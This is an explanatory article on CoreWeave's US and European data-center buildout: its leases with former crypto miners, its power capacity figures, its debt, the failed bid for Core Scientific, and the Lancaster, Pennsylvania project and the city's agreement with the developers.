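# CoreWeave's data-center buildout in the United States and Europe

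## What does CoreWeave lease, what does it own, and how is its size measured?

CoreWeave is an American cloud company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). Instead of buying chips, its customers run their AI models over a network on Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Bisnow (2025), a real-estate news outlet, named Microsoft and Meta among these customers. Most customers sign contracts lasting several years and pay for the agreed capacity whether they use it or not. The company began as a cryptocurrency miner. According to a company history that the Senate Commerce Committee published, its founders bought their first GPU in 2016 and later looked for other uses for their growing stock of chips, such as visual effects and then AI. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* dates the company's founding to September 2017 and the launch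 of its cloud platform to 2020. Revenue rose from $229 million in 2023 to $5.1 billion in 2025.

CoreWeave ran 43 data centers at the end of 2025, and its annual report said that it leased or licensed its existing data center space. A license gives it the right to use space without becoming a tenant. CoreWeave owns the equipment inside. Its property and equipment had cost $33.9 billion by that date, including $20.9 billion for servers, network gear and other technology, $9.4 billion for unfinished work, and $2.8 billion for data center equipment and improvements to rented buildings. The accounts had no separate line for land or buildings.

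### Active power, contracted power and the grid

The industry measures data centers by electrical capacity, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), because floor space is a poor guide to how many chips a building can run. CoreWeave reports two totals, active power and contracted power. Active power is the electrical capacity running at its sites on a given date. Contracted power is all the capacity the company has secured by lease or ownership, including active power and capacity at unbuilt sites, so adding the two totals would count active power twice.

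"Contracted" here refers to CoreWeave's rights to sites and power, not to customers' agreements to rent the capacity. CoreWeave expects to commit money and sign long-term power supply contracts for possible new data centers and expansions before it has customers for them. Active power does not measure sales either. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, points out that the company earns revenue only after the power is on, the racks are in place and the customer has accepted the capacity.

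Some of a site's electricity never reaches a computer. Cooling takes a share, and transformers and cables lose a little more. What remains for the computers is the IT power. Engineers express the relation as power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total power drawn by the site ÷ IT power

At a PUE of 1.25, a site that draws 100 MW has 80 MW for its computers. Companies may correctly quote either figure for the same building, so a landlord's figures may not be directly comparable with a tenant's.

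A site also needs a grid connection, which is an approved link, including a substation, through which it may draw a set amount of power. A new connection can take years because many of the steps must happen in sequence and the data center's developer controls few of them. The utility has to study whether its lines, and the power plants that supply them, can handle the new load at peak demand. If they can't, someone has to design and pay for upgrades, regulators may have to approve them, and any new lines need permits and land. The substation needs large transformers, which manufacturers often build to order. Other projects may also be waiting for the same capacity.

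CoreWeave listed access to power first among the risks in its annual report. It warned that limits on generation, transmission and distribution could keep it from getting enough capacity at new sites, and that power providers or regulators could attach heavy conditions to an approval, such as requiring the company to procure generation or post collateral.

A tenant can skip much of this wait by leasing a site that already has its connection. An old industrial plant or a Bitcoin mine may already have the right to draw a large amount of power, which can matter more to an AI company than the buildings. So former crypto miners became some of CoreWeave's most important landlords. Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* attributes 45% of CoreWeave's contracted power at the end of 2024 to one of them, Core Scientific.

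### Growth since 2023

In the table below, the year-end figures for active power and the contracted total for 2025 come from the annual report. The contracted total for 2024 comes from CoreWeave's IPO prospectus, as Bisnow reported it. The September 2025 figures come from Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Infrastructure to 2.9 GW, Triples Revenue* (2025), the March 2026 figures from MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and the June 2026 figures from CoreWeave's second-quarter results (2026). The last row comes from CoreWeave's web page *AI data centers*, whose power figures match those that Global Data Center Hub reported for the third quarter.

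| Date | Data centers | Active power | Contracted power | Active share of contracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 10 | about 70 MW | – | – |
| End of 2024 | 32 | about 360 MW | about 1.3 GW | 28% |
| September 2025 | – | 590 MW | 2.9 GW | 20% |
| End of 2025 | 43 | over 850 MW | about 3.1 GW | 27% |
| March 2026 | – | over 1 GW | over 3.5 GW | 29% |
| June 2026 | – | 1.5 GW | about 3.7 GW | 41% |
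| September 2026 | 52 | over 1.7 GW | over 4.6 GW | 37% |

Active power thus grew about 24-fold in 33 months. According to the company history from the Senate Commerce Committee, CoreWeave was running three data centers on about 10 MW "by 2023". This presumably means the start of 2023, since the annual report lists ten data centers and 70 MW at the end of that year.

In the most recent figures, 1.7 GW of CoreWeave's 4.6 GW of contracted capacity was running, or about 37%, leaving roughly 2.9 GW not yet in service. This ratio changes with the signing of deals as well as with construction. Between March and June 2026 it rose from 29% to 41% because nearly 500 MW came into service while the contracted total grew by only about 200 MW. In the next quarter the ratio fell, even though CoreWeave switched on about 200 MW, because it signed for more than 900 MW. A low ratio can therefore mean slow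 building or fast signing, and the only way to tell which is to check the dates promised for individual sites.

CoreWeave adds capacity unevenly. It brought 120 MW into service in the third quarter of 2025 and, according to its fourth-quarter results, about 260 MW in the fourth. The next additions were roughly 150 MW, nearly 500 MW and about 200 MW. Large sites come into service in phases, so one good or bad quarter is weak evidence about the pace of the whole program.

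The sites have also become much bigger. Average active power per data center rose from 7 MW at the end of 2023 to 11 MW a year later, 20 MW at the end of 2025 and about 33 MW at the latest count. Site sizes vary widely, and CoreWeave keeps smaller sites near its customers for inference (running finished models), where fast responses matter. The larger sites suit training. The company calls large individual blocks of power "critical" for its larger customers, who want big clusters of chips in one place.

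One of CoreWeave's two targets for active power is 1.85 GW by the end of 2026. The company kept that target in November, after US voters had backed tighter limits on data centers in a string of ballot measures, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Keeps Expansion Target as Voters Back Data-Center Limits* (2026). The target looks modest, because reaching it requires adding about 150 MW in the last quarter of the year, less than CoreWeave added in either of the two quarters before. Global Data Center Hub noted that the company raised its forecasts for revenue, profit and capital spending at the time but left the power target unchanged.

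The other target, at least 8 GW by 2030, is far more ambitious. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Michael Intrator stood by it in August 2026, when 18 states had restricted data center building or were considering significant restrictions. If "by 2030" means by the end of that year, CoreWeave must add about 370 MW per quarter from October 2026 onward, up from an average of about 280 MW per quarter over the preceding year.

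CoreWeave also has to find more sites. In his shareholder letter in the annual report, Intrator wrote of adding more than 5 GW to reach over 8 GW of active power. Active power was then only about 0.85 GW, so the sum appears to start from the 3.1 GW under contract. CoreWeave has since signed for another 1.5 GW, bringing its contracts to 4.6 GW. Even if every landlord and utility delivers in full, it will still need another 3.4 GW, for which it has disclosed no sites. Part of the contracted power is also far from the company's older markets, with more than 1.3 GW outside the United States in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain.

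### Colocation, long leases and self-build

CoreWeave holds its sites in three ways, which differ mainly in who pays for the building and who controls the power equipment.

In the simplest arrangement, colocation, CoreWeave rents space, power and cooling for its own computers in a data center that another company runs, often alongside other tenants. Flexential, a US data center operator, is a typical landlord of this kind. Colocation is quick if the hall is already built and has spare power, and it suits sites of a few megawatts. It suits the newest chips less well because they need dense racks and liquid cooling that older halls lack. CoreWeave said in its annual report that refitting such buildings takes time and money, and that they may still not meet all its requirements afterward. The tenant may also have no control over backup generators and fuel tanks, and after a power failure it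 may have to rely on the landlord as well as the utility to restore service.

For larger blocks of capacity, CoreWeave signs long leases on whole buildings or groups of buildings, many of which the landlord has yet to finish. The landlord may hand over a powered shell, which is a finished building with electricity connected, ready for a tenant to install computers. CoreWeave's data center leases generally run for an initial five to fifteen years, and some include options to extend for up to ten more. Certain leases also require CoreWeave to buy and install equipment on the premises, which it estimated would cost between $1.1 billion and $1.7 billion through 2027.

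One lease in the annual report covers several buildings on a single site with 393 MW of power, due in phases in 2026 and 2027. The landlord raises the money for construction, but CoreWeave's rent rises with construction costs, up to a ceiling. The rent comes to between $13.5 billion and $14.4 billion over sixteen years, or about $2.1 million to $2.3 million per megawatt per year, not including the cost of chips.

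Leases like this make up most of the gap between active and contracted power, and they bind CoreWeave. At the end of 2025, it owed $13.6 billion in future payments on operating leases that had already begun. It had also signed leases, mainly for data centers and offices, that would begin between 2026 and 2029 and cost an estimated $38.5 billion. That estimate excludes the 393 MW site and several other leases, for a combined 378 MW, whose rent was still uncertain. Contracted power is therefore a much firmer commitment than announced power, but it can still arrive late. In November 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that one of its data center providers was behind schedule.

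CoreWeave calls a site "self-build" when it develops the site itself instead of leasing it finished from a landlord. The best-known self-build project is in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. Intrator's reason for doing more of these projects is control over "physical and financial inputs". But CoreWeave also takes on construction risk, in a field where it says it has limited experience, and has to find more of the money itself. It already carried about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*.

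CoreWeave may own only a minority share of a data center it develops. In June 2025 it formed a joint venture with a developer for a campus in Kenilworth, New Jersey, which the annual report presents as the start of its move into developing its own data centers. The developer took 85% of the venture and CoreWeave 15%, in return for assets worth $57 million. CoreWeave manages the construction and will rent the completed buildings from the venture for an initial fifteen years, at a rent that again depends on what they cost to build.

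CoreWeave leased or licensed all of its existing data center space, with more than 850 MW of active power, at the end of 2025, the latest date for which it has disclosed a split between leased and owned sites. Its website now gives a total of 52 data centers without dividing them by owner.

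## Why did CoreWeave lease from former crypto miners, and what did it get?

Crypto miners could offer CoreWeave sites that already had a grid connection. Electricity is a Bitcoin mine's main running cost, so miners had spent years looking for places where it was cheap, often in small towns. Leasing from them gave CoreWeave access to their power and put its data centers in the same places.

### How the trade works

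The miner provides the land, the substation and the grid connection. CoreWeave signs a lease of twelve to fifteen years, and the miner does the extensive work of rebuilding the site for AI chips. Mining machines can run in simple air-cooled sheds, and a miner whose power fails loses little more than the income from the hours when the power is out. AI servers sit in much denser racks that need liquid cooling, and customers expect them to keep running, so the site also needs backup power.

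Core Scientific (2026), the largest of these landlords, told investors in July that a finished AI data center costs $11 million to $12 million per megawatt. That includes labor, design, permits, testing, the utility connection, and equipment such as transformers, generators and chillers, but not the chips. The estimate is for halls that Core Scientific is building for its next big tenant, the chipmaker AMD, so the earlier halls for CoreWeave may have cost less.

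CoreWeave and its landlord Core Scientific share construction costs. Core Scientific (2026) reported first-quarter capital spending of $389.2 million, of which CoreWeave funded $129.9 million, or a third. Some of the total went to sites for other tenants, so CoreWeave probably paid a larger share of the cost of its own halls. Core Scientific has also borrowed against CoreWeave's rent. It raised $3.3 billion at 7.75% interest through a bond tied to the CoreWeave project, according to MarketBeat's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The terms let Core Scientific spend the proceeds elsewhere, so CoreWeave's commitment to pay rent can help it build for other customers.

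CoreWeave buys the chips and pays for the electricity. In the second quarter of 2026, Core Scientific earned $98.8 million in license fees from its data center tenants and another $35.1 million in power fees (Core Scientific, 2026). It also recorded $35.1 million in power costs, because it passes the power bill on without a markup, so CoreWeave pays more if electricity prices rise.

A miner would agree to this because leasing was more profitable than mining. The same accounts show that Core Scientific's data center business had a gross margin of 59% that quarter, while its own mining lost 56 cents for every dollar of revenue. By then it was mining mainly to offset the cost of electricity it had already contracted to buy. *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Adam Sullivan, expects the company to stop mining by the end of 2026.

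### The landlords and their sites

The table below compares three landlords' leases. Core Scientific's contract value is an estimate based on the company's July 2026 report of more than $24 billion in total contracted revenue, including more than $14 billion from AMD. The figures for Applied Digital, a data center developer, cover only its first two buildings and come from its press release in AIwire's *Applied Digital and CoreWeave Ink 15-Year Deal* (2025). The figures for Galaxy Digital, a cryptocurrency and investment company, come from its August 2025 announcements.

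| Landlord | Site | IT power | Initial term | Contract value | Value per MW per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | Five campuses in four states | 590 MW | 12 years | about $10 billion | about $1.4 million |
| Galaxy Digital | Helios, West Texas | 526 MW | 15 years | over $15 billion | about $1.9 million |
| Applied Digital | Ellendale, North Dakota | 250 MW | about 15 years | about $7 billion | about $1.9 million |

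Core Scientific's leases are the cheapest. For comparison, the 393 MW lease in CoreWeave's annual report costs at least $2.1 million per megawatt per year. Part of the gap is probably due to the construction costs that CoreWeave pays itself. The Core Scientific deals are also the oldest, and former miners may have had less bargaining power in 2024.

CoreWeave's relationship with Core Scientific began in 2024 with a 16 MW lease in Austin, Texas, and now also covers sites in Denton, Texas; Marble, North Carolina; Muskogee, Oklahoma; and Dalton, Georgia. Core Scientific has handed over most of the capacity. NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026) reports that the company was charging rent on 485 MW at the end of September 2026, up from 225 MW six months earlier. It also reports that roughly 100 MW more was in testing before handover and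 that the second phase of Dalton was due by early 2027.

Core Scientific took almost two years, from announcement to final handover, to convert its Marble site for CoreWeave. In June 2024, it announced that CoreWeave would get about 70 MW there, out of 100 MW of power at the site. It had delivered two of the three halls by March 2026 and handed over the last in May. *CoreWeave Marble NC*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI data centers, puts the finished site at 65 MW of IT power, 79,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $2.5 billion.

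Sources disagree about whether Muskogee is running. *Core Scientific Energizes 350MW, Secures 590MW CoreWeave Build for Early 2027 Completion*, Rallies' summary of Core Scientific's March 2026 results, reports that the 70 MW first phase was connected to power and being commissioned. On July 9, Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Muskogee OK* still listed no IT power online. Satellite images from June showed a finished building with work continuing around it, and Epoch AI expected it to start running by the end of the year. On July 28, however, Core Scientific said that four of its five CoreWeave campuses were substantially complete, that it had been billing for 437 MW since mid-July, and that only Dalton's second phase remained.

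The capacity figures support Core Scientific's account. Denton (262 MW), Marble (65 MW), Austin (16 MW) and the first phase of Dalton, which MarketBeat (2026) puts at 30 MW, add up to 373 MW, so the company could hardly have been billing for 437 MW without Muskogee. CoreWeave was therefore very likely paying for Muskogee by mid-July, but it may not yet have been using the site, because a landlord can start charging rent when it hands over a hall, before the tenant's chips are running. Epoch AI's projection of 153 MW for Muskogee includes a second building that CoreWeave has not leased. AMD has since taken space at the site.

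Galaxy's Helios campus is another former Bitcoin mine. CoreWeave first leased 133 MW of IT power there for fifteen years, supported by a 200 MW private substation, according to Structure Research's *CoreWeave leases triple-digit MW data centre capacity from Galaxy Digital* (2025). By August 2025, CoreWeave had exercised options on the rest of the campus's approved power, bringing its total to 526 MW of IT power out of 800 MW from the grid. Galaxy planned to begin handing over the first phase in the first half of 2026. At Helios, as at Marble and Muskogee, only about two-thirds of the site's power is available for computers.

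The Ellendale campus began as a crypto mine, according to CRE Daily's *CoreWeave Lease Drives $7B AI Expansion*, but it is less of a conversion because Applied Digital started a separate building rather than simply refitting the mining sheds. Fierce Network's *CoreWeave leases 250 MW from Applied Digital's AI factory in North Dakota* reports that the company broke ground on the 100 MW building, designed for high-performance computing, in October 2023. CoreWeave signed twenty months later, so it got a head start on construction as well as on power.

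The June 2025 leases covered that building, due at the end of 2025, and a 150 MW building due in mid-2026. CoreWeave also had an option on a third building of 150 MW, which could open in 2027. It exercised the option in August 2025, bringing its total at Ellendale to 400 MW. Applied Digital announced in November 2025 that the first building was ready.

The newest lease is also the least certain. *Blockfusion USA Subsidiary Signs 15-year Lease With CoreWeave* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that Blockfusion, which runs a crypto-mining site in Niagara Falls, New York, announced on September 16, 2026, that a subsidiary had signed CoreWeave as its anchor tenant for fifteen years. CoreWeave had not confirmed the deal when Holloway wrote about it the same day in *CoreWeave Signs 15-Year Niagara Falls Lease With Blockfusion* (2026). Blockfusion was preparing to go public by merging with a listed shell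 company, so it had good reason to publicize a well-known tenant. Until CoreWeave confirms the lease, the site should be counted as announced, not confirmed.

### What is inside Denton?

Denton is the largest of the Core Scientific sites. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*, updated in August 2026, estimates that it has 262 MW of IT power and 253,000 H100-equivalents, at a capital cost of $9.9 billion. OpenAI is the likely user.

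Epoch AI bases such figures on satellite images and state building records, which show which buildings are finished, and on Core Scientific's disclosures, which show how much power capacity the company has delivered. It then estimates how many chips that power could support, assuming they are Nvidia B200s, and converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each type of chip can perform per second. Denton's total is 5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ for each H100-equivalent.

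By this account, construction began in November 2024 and the first 8 MW started running in May 2025. The site had 67 MW at the end of 2025, 131 MW in early March 2026 and 262 MW in early July. Core Scientific plans to turn one more building into a data hall by May 2027, which would raise the total to 282 MW.

The power figure is fairly reliable, although it isn't an independent measurement. It nearly matches the 260 MW in CoreWeave's contract, and satellite images add evidence that the buildings exist and look finished. The chip count is less certain because satellites can't see inside a server hall. Epoch AI assumes the same type of chip at Denton and Marble, but its estimates work out to about 970 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Denton and about 1,220 at Marble. If the two sites do have similar hardware, one of the counts could be off by a fifth or more.

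The $9.9 billion cost estimate, about $38 million per megawatt, gives a rough idea of how landlord and tenant divide the investment. At Core Scientific's current construction costs, the buildings and their power and cooling equipment would account for about $3 billion. The other $7 billion or so would be for chips, servers and networking, which CoreWeave has to buy. If a building is late, computer equipment that cost more than twice as much as the building can be left waiting to be installed.

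### The failed bid for Core Scientific

In July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific for about $9 billion in stock. It expected the purchase to eliminate more than $10 billion in future rent over twelve years, roughly the full value of its leases with Core Scientific. CoreWeave would have had to finance and run the buildings itself, which would have offset some of the savings. But it would have gained control of construction at its largest landlord, and of power at mines that Core Scientific had yet to convert.

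CoreWeave offered Core Scientific's shareholders 0.1235 of a CoreWeave share for each share they held, according to Core Scientific (2025). Because the ratio was fixed, the value of the offer would fall whenever CoreWeave's share price did. Two Seas Capital, a large shareholder in Core Scientific, led the opposition. It objected to the lack of protection against such a fall and argued that the offer undervalued Core Scientific while demand for its power was growing. The deal did not get enough votes at the shareholder meeting on October 30, 2025, and the companies ended the agreement.

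CoreWeave did not raise its offer. In CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Intrator said that Core Scientific's shareholders had wanted more than the company was worth to CoreWeave, and that the outcome would not hurt CoreWeave's growth plans. The leases stayed in force. By then, CoreWeave also depended less on Core Scientific. No provider accounted for more than about 20% of its contracted power, whereas Core Scientific had accounted for 45% at the end of 2024.

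The shareholders were right to worry about CoreWeave's stock. Ehsan reports that CoreWeave closed at $46.40 and Core Scientific at $11.76 on November 6, 2026. At the agreed ratio, a Core Scientific share would have become about $5.73 worth of CoreWeave stock. The comparison is rough, because the combined company might have traded at a different price.

CoreWeave lost its chance to control the rest of Core Scientific's power. In July 2026, AMD agreed to back leases on about 530 MW across five Core Scientific sites, including Dalton and Muskogee. AMD also has an exclusive right to reserve up to 2 GW more under certain conditions.

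### Was the shortage in buildings or electricity?

CoreWeave disclosed its construction delay less than two weeks after the vote. An analyst asked whether the late developer was Core Scientific, but Intrator declined to name any provider. In December 2025 The Wall Street Journal identified the site as Denton. It reported that rain and wind had delayed concrete work by about 60 days and that design changes had caused further delays. Epoch AI's timeline fits this account. Core Scientific had planned to have about 48 MW running at Denton by mid-2025 but had reached only 67 MW by the end of the year.

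Gerut (2025) reported in *CoreWeave’s earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue* that CoreWeave cut its forecast for 2025 capital spending from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion. The cut was mostly a matter of timing, because CoreWeave counts equipment as capital spending only once it is in service. Until then, it records the equipment as construction in progress, which rose by $2.8 billion in the third quarter to $6.9 billion. Chief financial officer Nitin Agrawal expected most of the delayed spending to be counted in the first quarter of 2026.

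The effect on revenue was much smaller, with CoreWeave lowering the midpoint of its 2025 revenue forecast by $150 million, to $5.1 billion. The affected customer agreed to a later schedule without reducing the value of its contract. Intrator expected nearly all of the delay to be resolved in the first quarter, but at Denton only about half of the planned capacity was running in early March, and the rest took until July.

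Discussing the delay, Intrator told analysts that there was "plenty of power right now" and would be enough for the next couple of years, but that the industry lacked powered shells. He mentioned CoreWeave's self-build projects as one way to limit such delays.

Core Scientific's progress reports support him on CoreWeave's existing sites. By March 2026, the company had connected about 350 MW to power for CoreWeave (Core Scientific, 2026), but according to Rallies it was charging rent on only about 200 MW. The other 150 MW had electricity but no halls ready for a paying tenant. Denton and Marble each took 20 to 23 months to complete, counting from the start of construction or the first announcement, even though both sites already had a grid connection.

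But CoreWeave leased these sites because they had power, so they are poor evidence that power is plentiful in general. In early 2026 Core Scientific paid about $233 million for land and power at a new site in Hunt County, Texas, or more than $500,000 per megawatt before any construction (Core Scientific, 2026). The site should support about 430 MW and came with an approved schedule for connecting to the Texas grid. The company's next group of possible sites, totaling more than 2 GW, might not get its first power until between late 2028 and 2030. Global Data Center Hub still called power the bottleneck in November 2026.

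The term "powered shell" also blurs Intrator's distinction, since a shell needs transformers and switchgear as well as walls. His claim holds for the capacity CoreWeave had under contract in late 2025, where unfinished buildings were the more immediate problem. It is much less convincing for the sites CoreWeave still has to find.

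## Why did CoreWeave start building its own sites, and where does Lancaster stand?

CoreWeave started building its own sites mainly because it cannot control a landlord's schedule. Intrator made the case for building in November 2025, on the same call in which he disclosed the late developer. According to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave's great AI infrastructure race*, he described it as a way of "derisking" delivery across all of the company's sites and said it would give CoreWeave firsthand information about supply chains. A company that orders its own transformers and chillers learns about a shortage from the manufacturer, while a tenant may not find out until the landlord moves the handover date. Intrator presented self-build as a supplement to leasing, calling it "an additional piece of the puzzle".

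More control over construction at Denton might have let CoreWeave settle the design changes sooner and warn its customer earlier, but rain and wind would still have delayed the concrete.

Building its own sites also ties up CoreWeave's money for longer, because it has to pay for land, a substation and perhaps two years of construction before a customer pays for any computing. At Core Scientific's current prices, 100 MW of finished halls would cost $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion, excluding chips. Leased sites also require spending before they bring in revenue, though the gap is smaller. Agrawal told analysts on the same call that large new deployments would reduce CoreWeave's margin for a while, because data center costs begin before revenue does.

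### How debt limits building

CoreWeave has little room to borrow for construction. It has almost $47 billion of debt, and Dina reports that interest cost it $846 million in the third quarter of 2026, about four times its operating income of $207 million. Agrawal said that at current yields CoreWeave did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent level through 2027, and he projected less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt of any kind over that period. Parent-level debt is what CoreWeave itself owes, not loans a subsidiary takes out against a particular customer contract and its chips.

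CoreWeave expects customers' prepayments and hardware partners to cover most of its spending in 2027. It expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months of its November results. It was also arranging a loan tied to customer contracts, and early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half of what its junk bonds pay. Prepayments and contract-backed loans both require a signed customer, so this financing favors sites that already have one, in buildings that someone else pays for, over a half-built data center with no customer.

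A rough calculation suggests that CoreWeave can build some sites itself but could hardly build most of them without money from partners such as its landlords. Epoch AI's estimates for Denton and Marble imply a cost of $38 million per megawatt of IT power, of which about $26 million to $27 million is for chips, servers and networking. To reach its 8 GW target, CoreWeave needs to add about 1.5 GW a year, so equipment alone would cost roughly $39 billion a year. That is the top of its forecast for 2026 capital spending, $37 billion to $39 billion. Paying for all the buildings as well would add around $17 billion a year.

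### Who is building Lancaster?

CoreWeave announced the Lancaster project on July 15, 2025, at an energy summit in Pittsburgh hosted by Senator Dave McCormick, and pledged about $6 billion. The data center would start at 100 MW and might grow to 300 MW, according to NJBIZ's *CoreWeave to invest $6B in new Pennsylvania AI data center*. CoreWeave promised nearly 600 construction jobs and about 70 permanent ones, possibly rising to 175.

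The site, at 216 Greenfield Road, is a former LSC Communications printing plant. Machine Investment Group, a property investor, bought it in February 2025 along with a second LSC plant at 1375 Harrisburg Pike. CommercialSearch's *CoreWeave to Deploy $6B for Pennsylvania Data Center* gives the price as $130 million for 144 acres. Machine is developing both sites with Chirisa Technology Parks, a data center developer, under the name Lancaster AI Hub. ENR's *Turner-Wohlsen JV Will Build $6B Pennsylvania Data Center for Startup CoreWeave* reports that the builder is a joint venture of two contractors, Turner Construction and Wohlsen.

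CoreWeave is the sole tenant at Lancaster. In September 2025, the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital had joined Chirisa and Machine in a venture that included $4 billion of funding for the Lancaster developments. Lancaster is the best-known project described as a self-build, but it fits that description only loosely because other companies own the land, raise the money for the buildings and deal with the city. Kenilworth is a better example, because CoreWeave manages the construction there. Lancaster looks more like an early, very large lease, so CoreWeave may have less control over its schedule.

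### What would $6 billion buy?

At $38 million per megawatt, $6 billion would build and equip about 160 MW of IT power, which is more than Lancaster's first 100 MW and just over half of its full 300 MW. This estimate depends on three assumptions.

The $38 million includes the building, which Blue Owl's venture appears to be financing at Lancaster. If CoreWeave's $6 billion goes only to equipment, at about $26.5 million per megawatt, it would be enough for roughly 225 MW.

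The cost also depends on whether the announced 100 MW and 300 MW are IT power or the power of the whole site, which CoreWeave did not specify in its announcement. The table shows the cost of the full 300 MW for three cases, the last of which uses the ratio at Marble and Helios.

| Meaning of "300 MW" | IT power | Equipment only | Buildings and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 300 MW | $8.0 billion | $11.4 billion |
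| Site power, PUE of 1.25 | 240 MW | $6.4 billion | $9.1 billion |
| Site power, two-thirds for computers | 200 MW | $5.3 billion | $7.6 billion |

CoreWeave's $6 billion pledge comes closest to the cost of equipping the whole site if 300 MW is site power and the owners pay for the buildings. The developers put the cost of the entire hub at $10 billion, which equals CoreWeave's pledge plus the venture's $4 billion. That may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with CoreWeave paying for the equipment and the owners paying for the buildings.

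Third, Epoch AI's estimates assume Nvidia B200s, but Lancaster will open in 2027, when CoreWeave will probably be installing newer chips. If those cost more per megawatt, $6 billion will fill less of the site.

The budget for Lancaster's second building is hard to reconcile with these figures. Reber (2025), in *Data center's second phase expected to cost up to $2.5 billion*, describes a two-story, 735,128-square-foot building and says the $2.5 billion includes computer equipment. At Epoch AI's cost per megawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for only about 66 MW. Either the second building will use much less power than its size suggests, or the budget leaves out most of the chips.

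### Power for a former printing plant

The site gets its power from the local utility, PPL Electric Utilities. The developers plan a new PPL substation and switchyard west of the buildings, and told Reber that they were spending $200 million on grid upgrades. The need for a new substation suggests that the printing plant's connection was far too small for a data center. The former mines are therefore stronger evidence than Lancaster that CoreWeave goes where a large connection already exists. The old plant's main advantage may have been its building, since reusing the footprint exempted the first phase from a planning review.

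The grid work costs about 2% of the hub's $10 billion. A developer would gladly pay that much for a faster connection, so the cost is a poor measure of how scarce power is in Lancaster. The date when PPL can deliver the full load is more important.

The city's agreement with the developers doesn't specify how many megawatts each building will use. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) lists this as one of the agreement's weaknesses. At a council meeting in July 2026, a resident said that the two sites would use as much energy in a year as all of Lancaster. The claim is plausible, because a constant load of 100 MW uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, about as much as 80,000 average American homes, and the city has fewer than 60,000 residents.

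### The city's agreement and the residents' objections

Lancaster's zoning rules did not mention data centers when the developers arrived. In February 2025, the zoning officer classified the two projects as "wholesale trade and storage", a use already allowed at both addresses. Frank Arcoleo, a resident, appealed, arguing that the category was meant for warehouses (Reber, 2025, *Lancaster city data centers face zoning hearing, possible new regulations*). The planning commission wanted to question the mayor and the zoning officer about the decision, but canceled its hearing after both declined to attend (Reber, 2025, *Planners cancel data center hearing after Lancaster city mayor, zoning officer decline*).

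Construction of the first building went ahead while Arcoleo's appeal was pending. Arcoleo gave a figure of $7.8 million for the construction permit alone, according to Keystone Newsroom's *Lancaster residents oppose plans for new AI data centers*.

The city had few ways to refuse the project. Pennsylvania municipalities cannot ban a land use outright, and the planning commission has to approve any plan that complies with the city's development rules. Lancaster's noise ordinance also doesn't cover industrial noise (Reber, *Data center noise won’t be regulated by Lancaster city ordinances*). So the city negotiated a community benefits agreement, a contract with the developers. The council approved it in November 2025, although residents urged members to delay or reject it (LancasterOnline, *Lancaster City Council votes to approve data center benefits agreement*, 2025).

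The City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* sets out the main terms:

- The sites may not be louder than existing background noise at nearby homes and parks.
- Each campus may use at most 20,000 gallons of city water a day. The previous user averaged 100,000 to 125,000.
- All buildings must use 100% clean electricity.
- The owners pay $10 million into an economic development fund and another $10 million into a fund for sustainability and clean energy, in installments as the buildings go up.
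- If the owners break a commitment and fail to fix it within 30 to 60 days, the city can go to court and ask for remedies up to a shutdown.

The developers get no tax breaks from the city.

The water limit is clear and easy to check, but the energy promise is much weaker. According to Columbia Law School, the owners can meet it by buying renewable energy credits, certificates for clean power generated elsewhere, while the data centers run on ordinary grid electricity. If they miss the target, they owe only payments from a $10 million letter of credit. The noise limit also has a gap, since the agreement sets no decibel level and seems to test each campus separately. Residents complained about the process, and the community group Lancaster Stands Up said it received the text only two days before the vote.

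In return, the developers got protection from later rules. In July 2026 the council approved zoning restrictions that cut the number of properties eligible for data centers from about 200 to 16 and required public hearings for each new project. Mahfuz (2026), in *Lancaster City Council votes to pass amendment to regulate data centers*, reports that the council exempted the two existing projects and that members attributed the exemption to the benefits agreement. Residents at the meeting said the projects had caught them by surprise and asked for a pause. They worried about noise, water pollution and strain on a grid that had problems during storms earlier that month.

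### Construction at the end of 2026

No part of Lancaster is running yet. In late November 2026, the *CoreWeave* page for the site in Baxtel's data center directory listed the first building as under construction, with completion planned for summer 2027. Chirisa gave the same date in August 2025, so the published schedule has not slipped.

The second building is much less certain. The developers had hoped to break ground in summer 2026 and open it in the second half of 2027. But the planning commission gave their preliminary plan conditional approval only on July 1, 2026, according to Govly's *Planning Commission Meeting* (2026), and the developers still needed approval of a final plan. The building also faces a zoning appeal, which the developer asked a judge to block, according to a headline repeated in a notice from the law firm Fox Rothschild, *Data Center Developer Asks Judge to Block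 Lancaster City Zoning Appeal*. Baxtel reports that a judge put the zoning hearing on hold in September, which leaves the dispute unsettled. If work started in early 2027 and took two years, like the first phase, the building would open in early 2029.

The status of the Harrisburg Pike site is less clear. Chirisa had no timeline for it in July 2025, but a year later residents described both projects as under construction. Builders are working on the first phase of the 300 MW that CoreWeave announced, and the rest depends on approvals that the developers do not fully have.

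### What does Governor Shapiro's order change?

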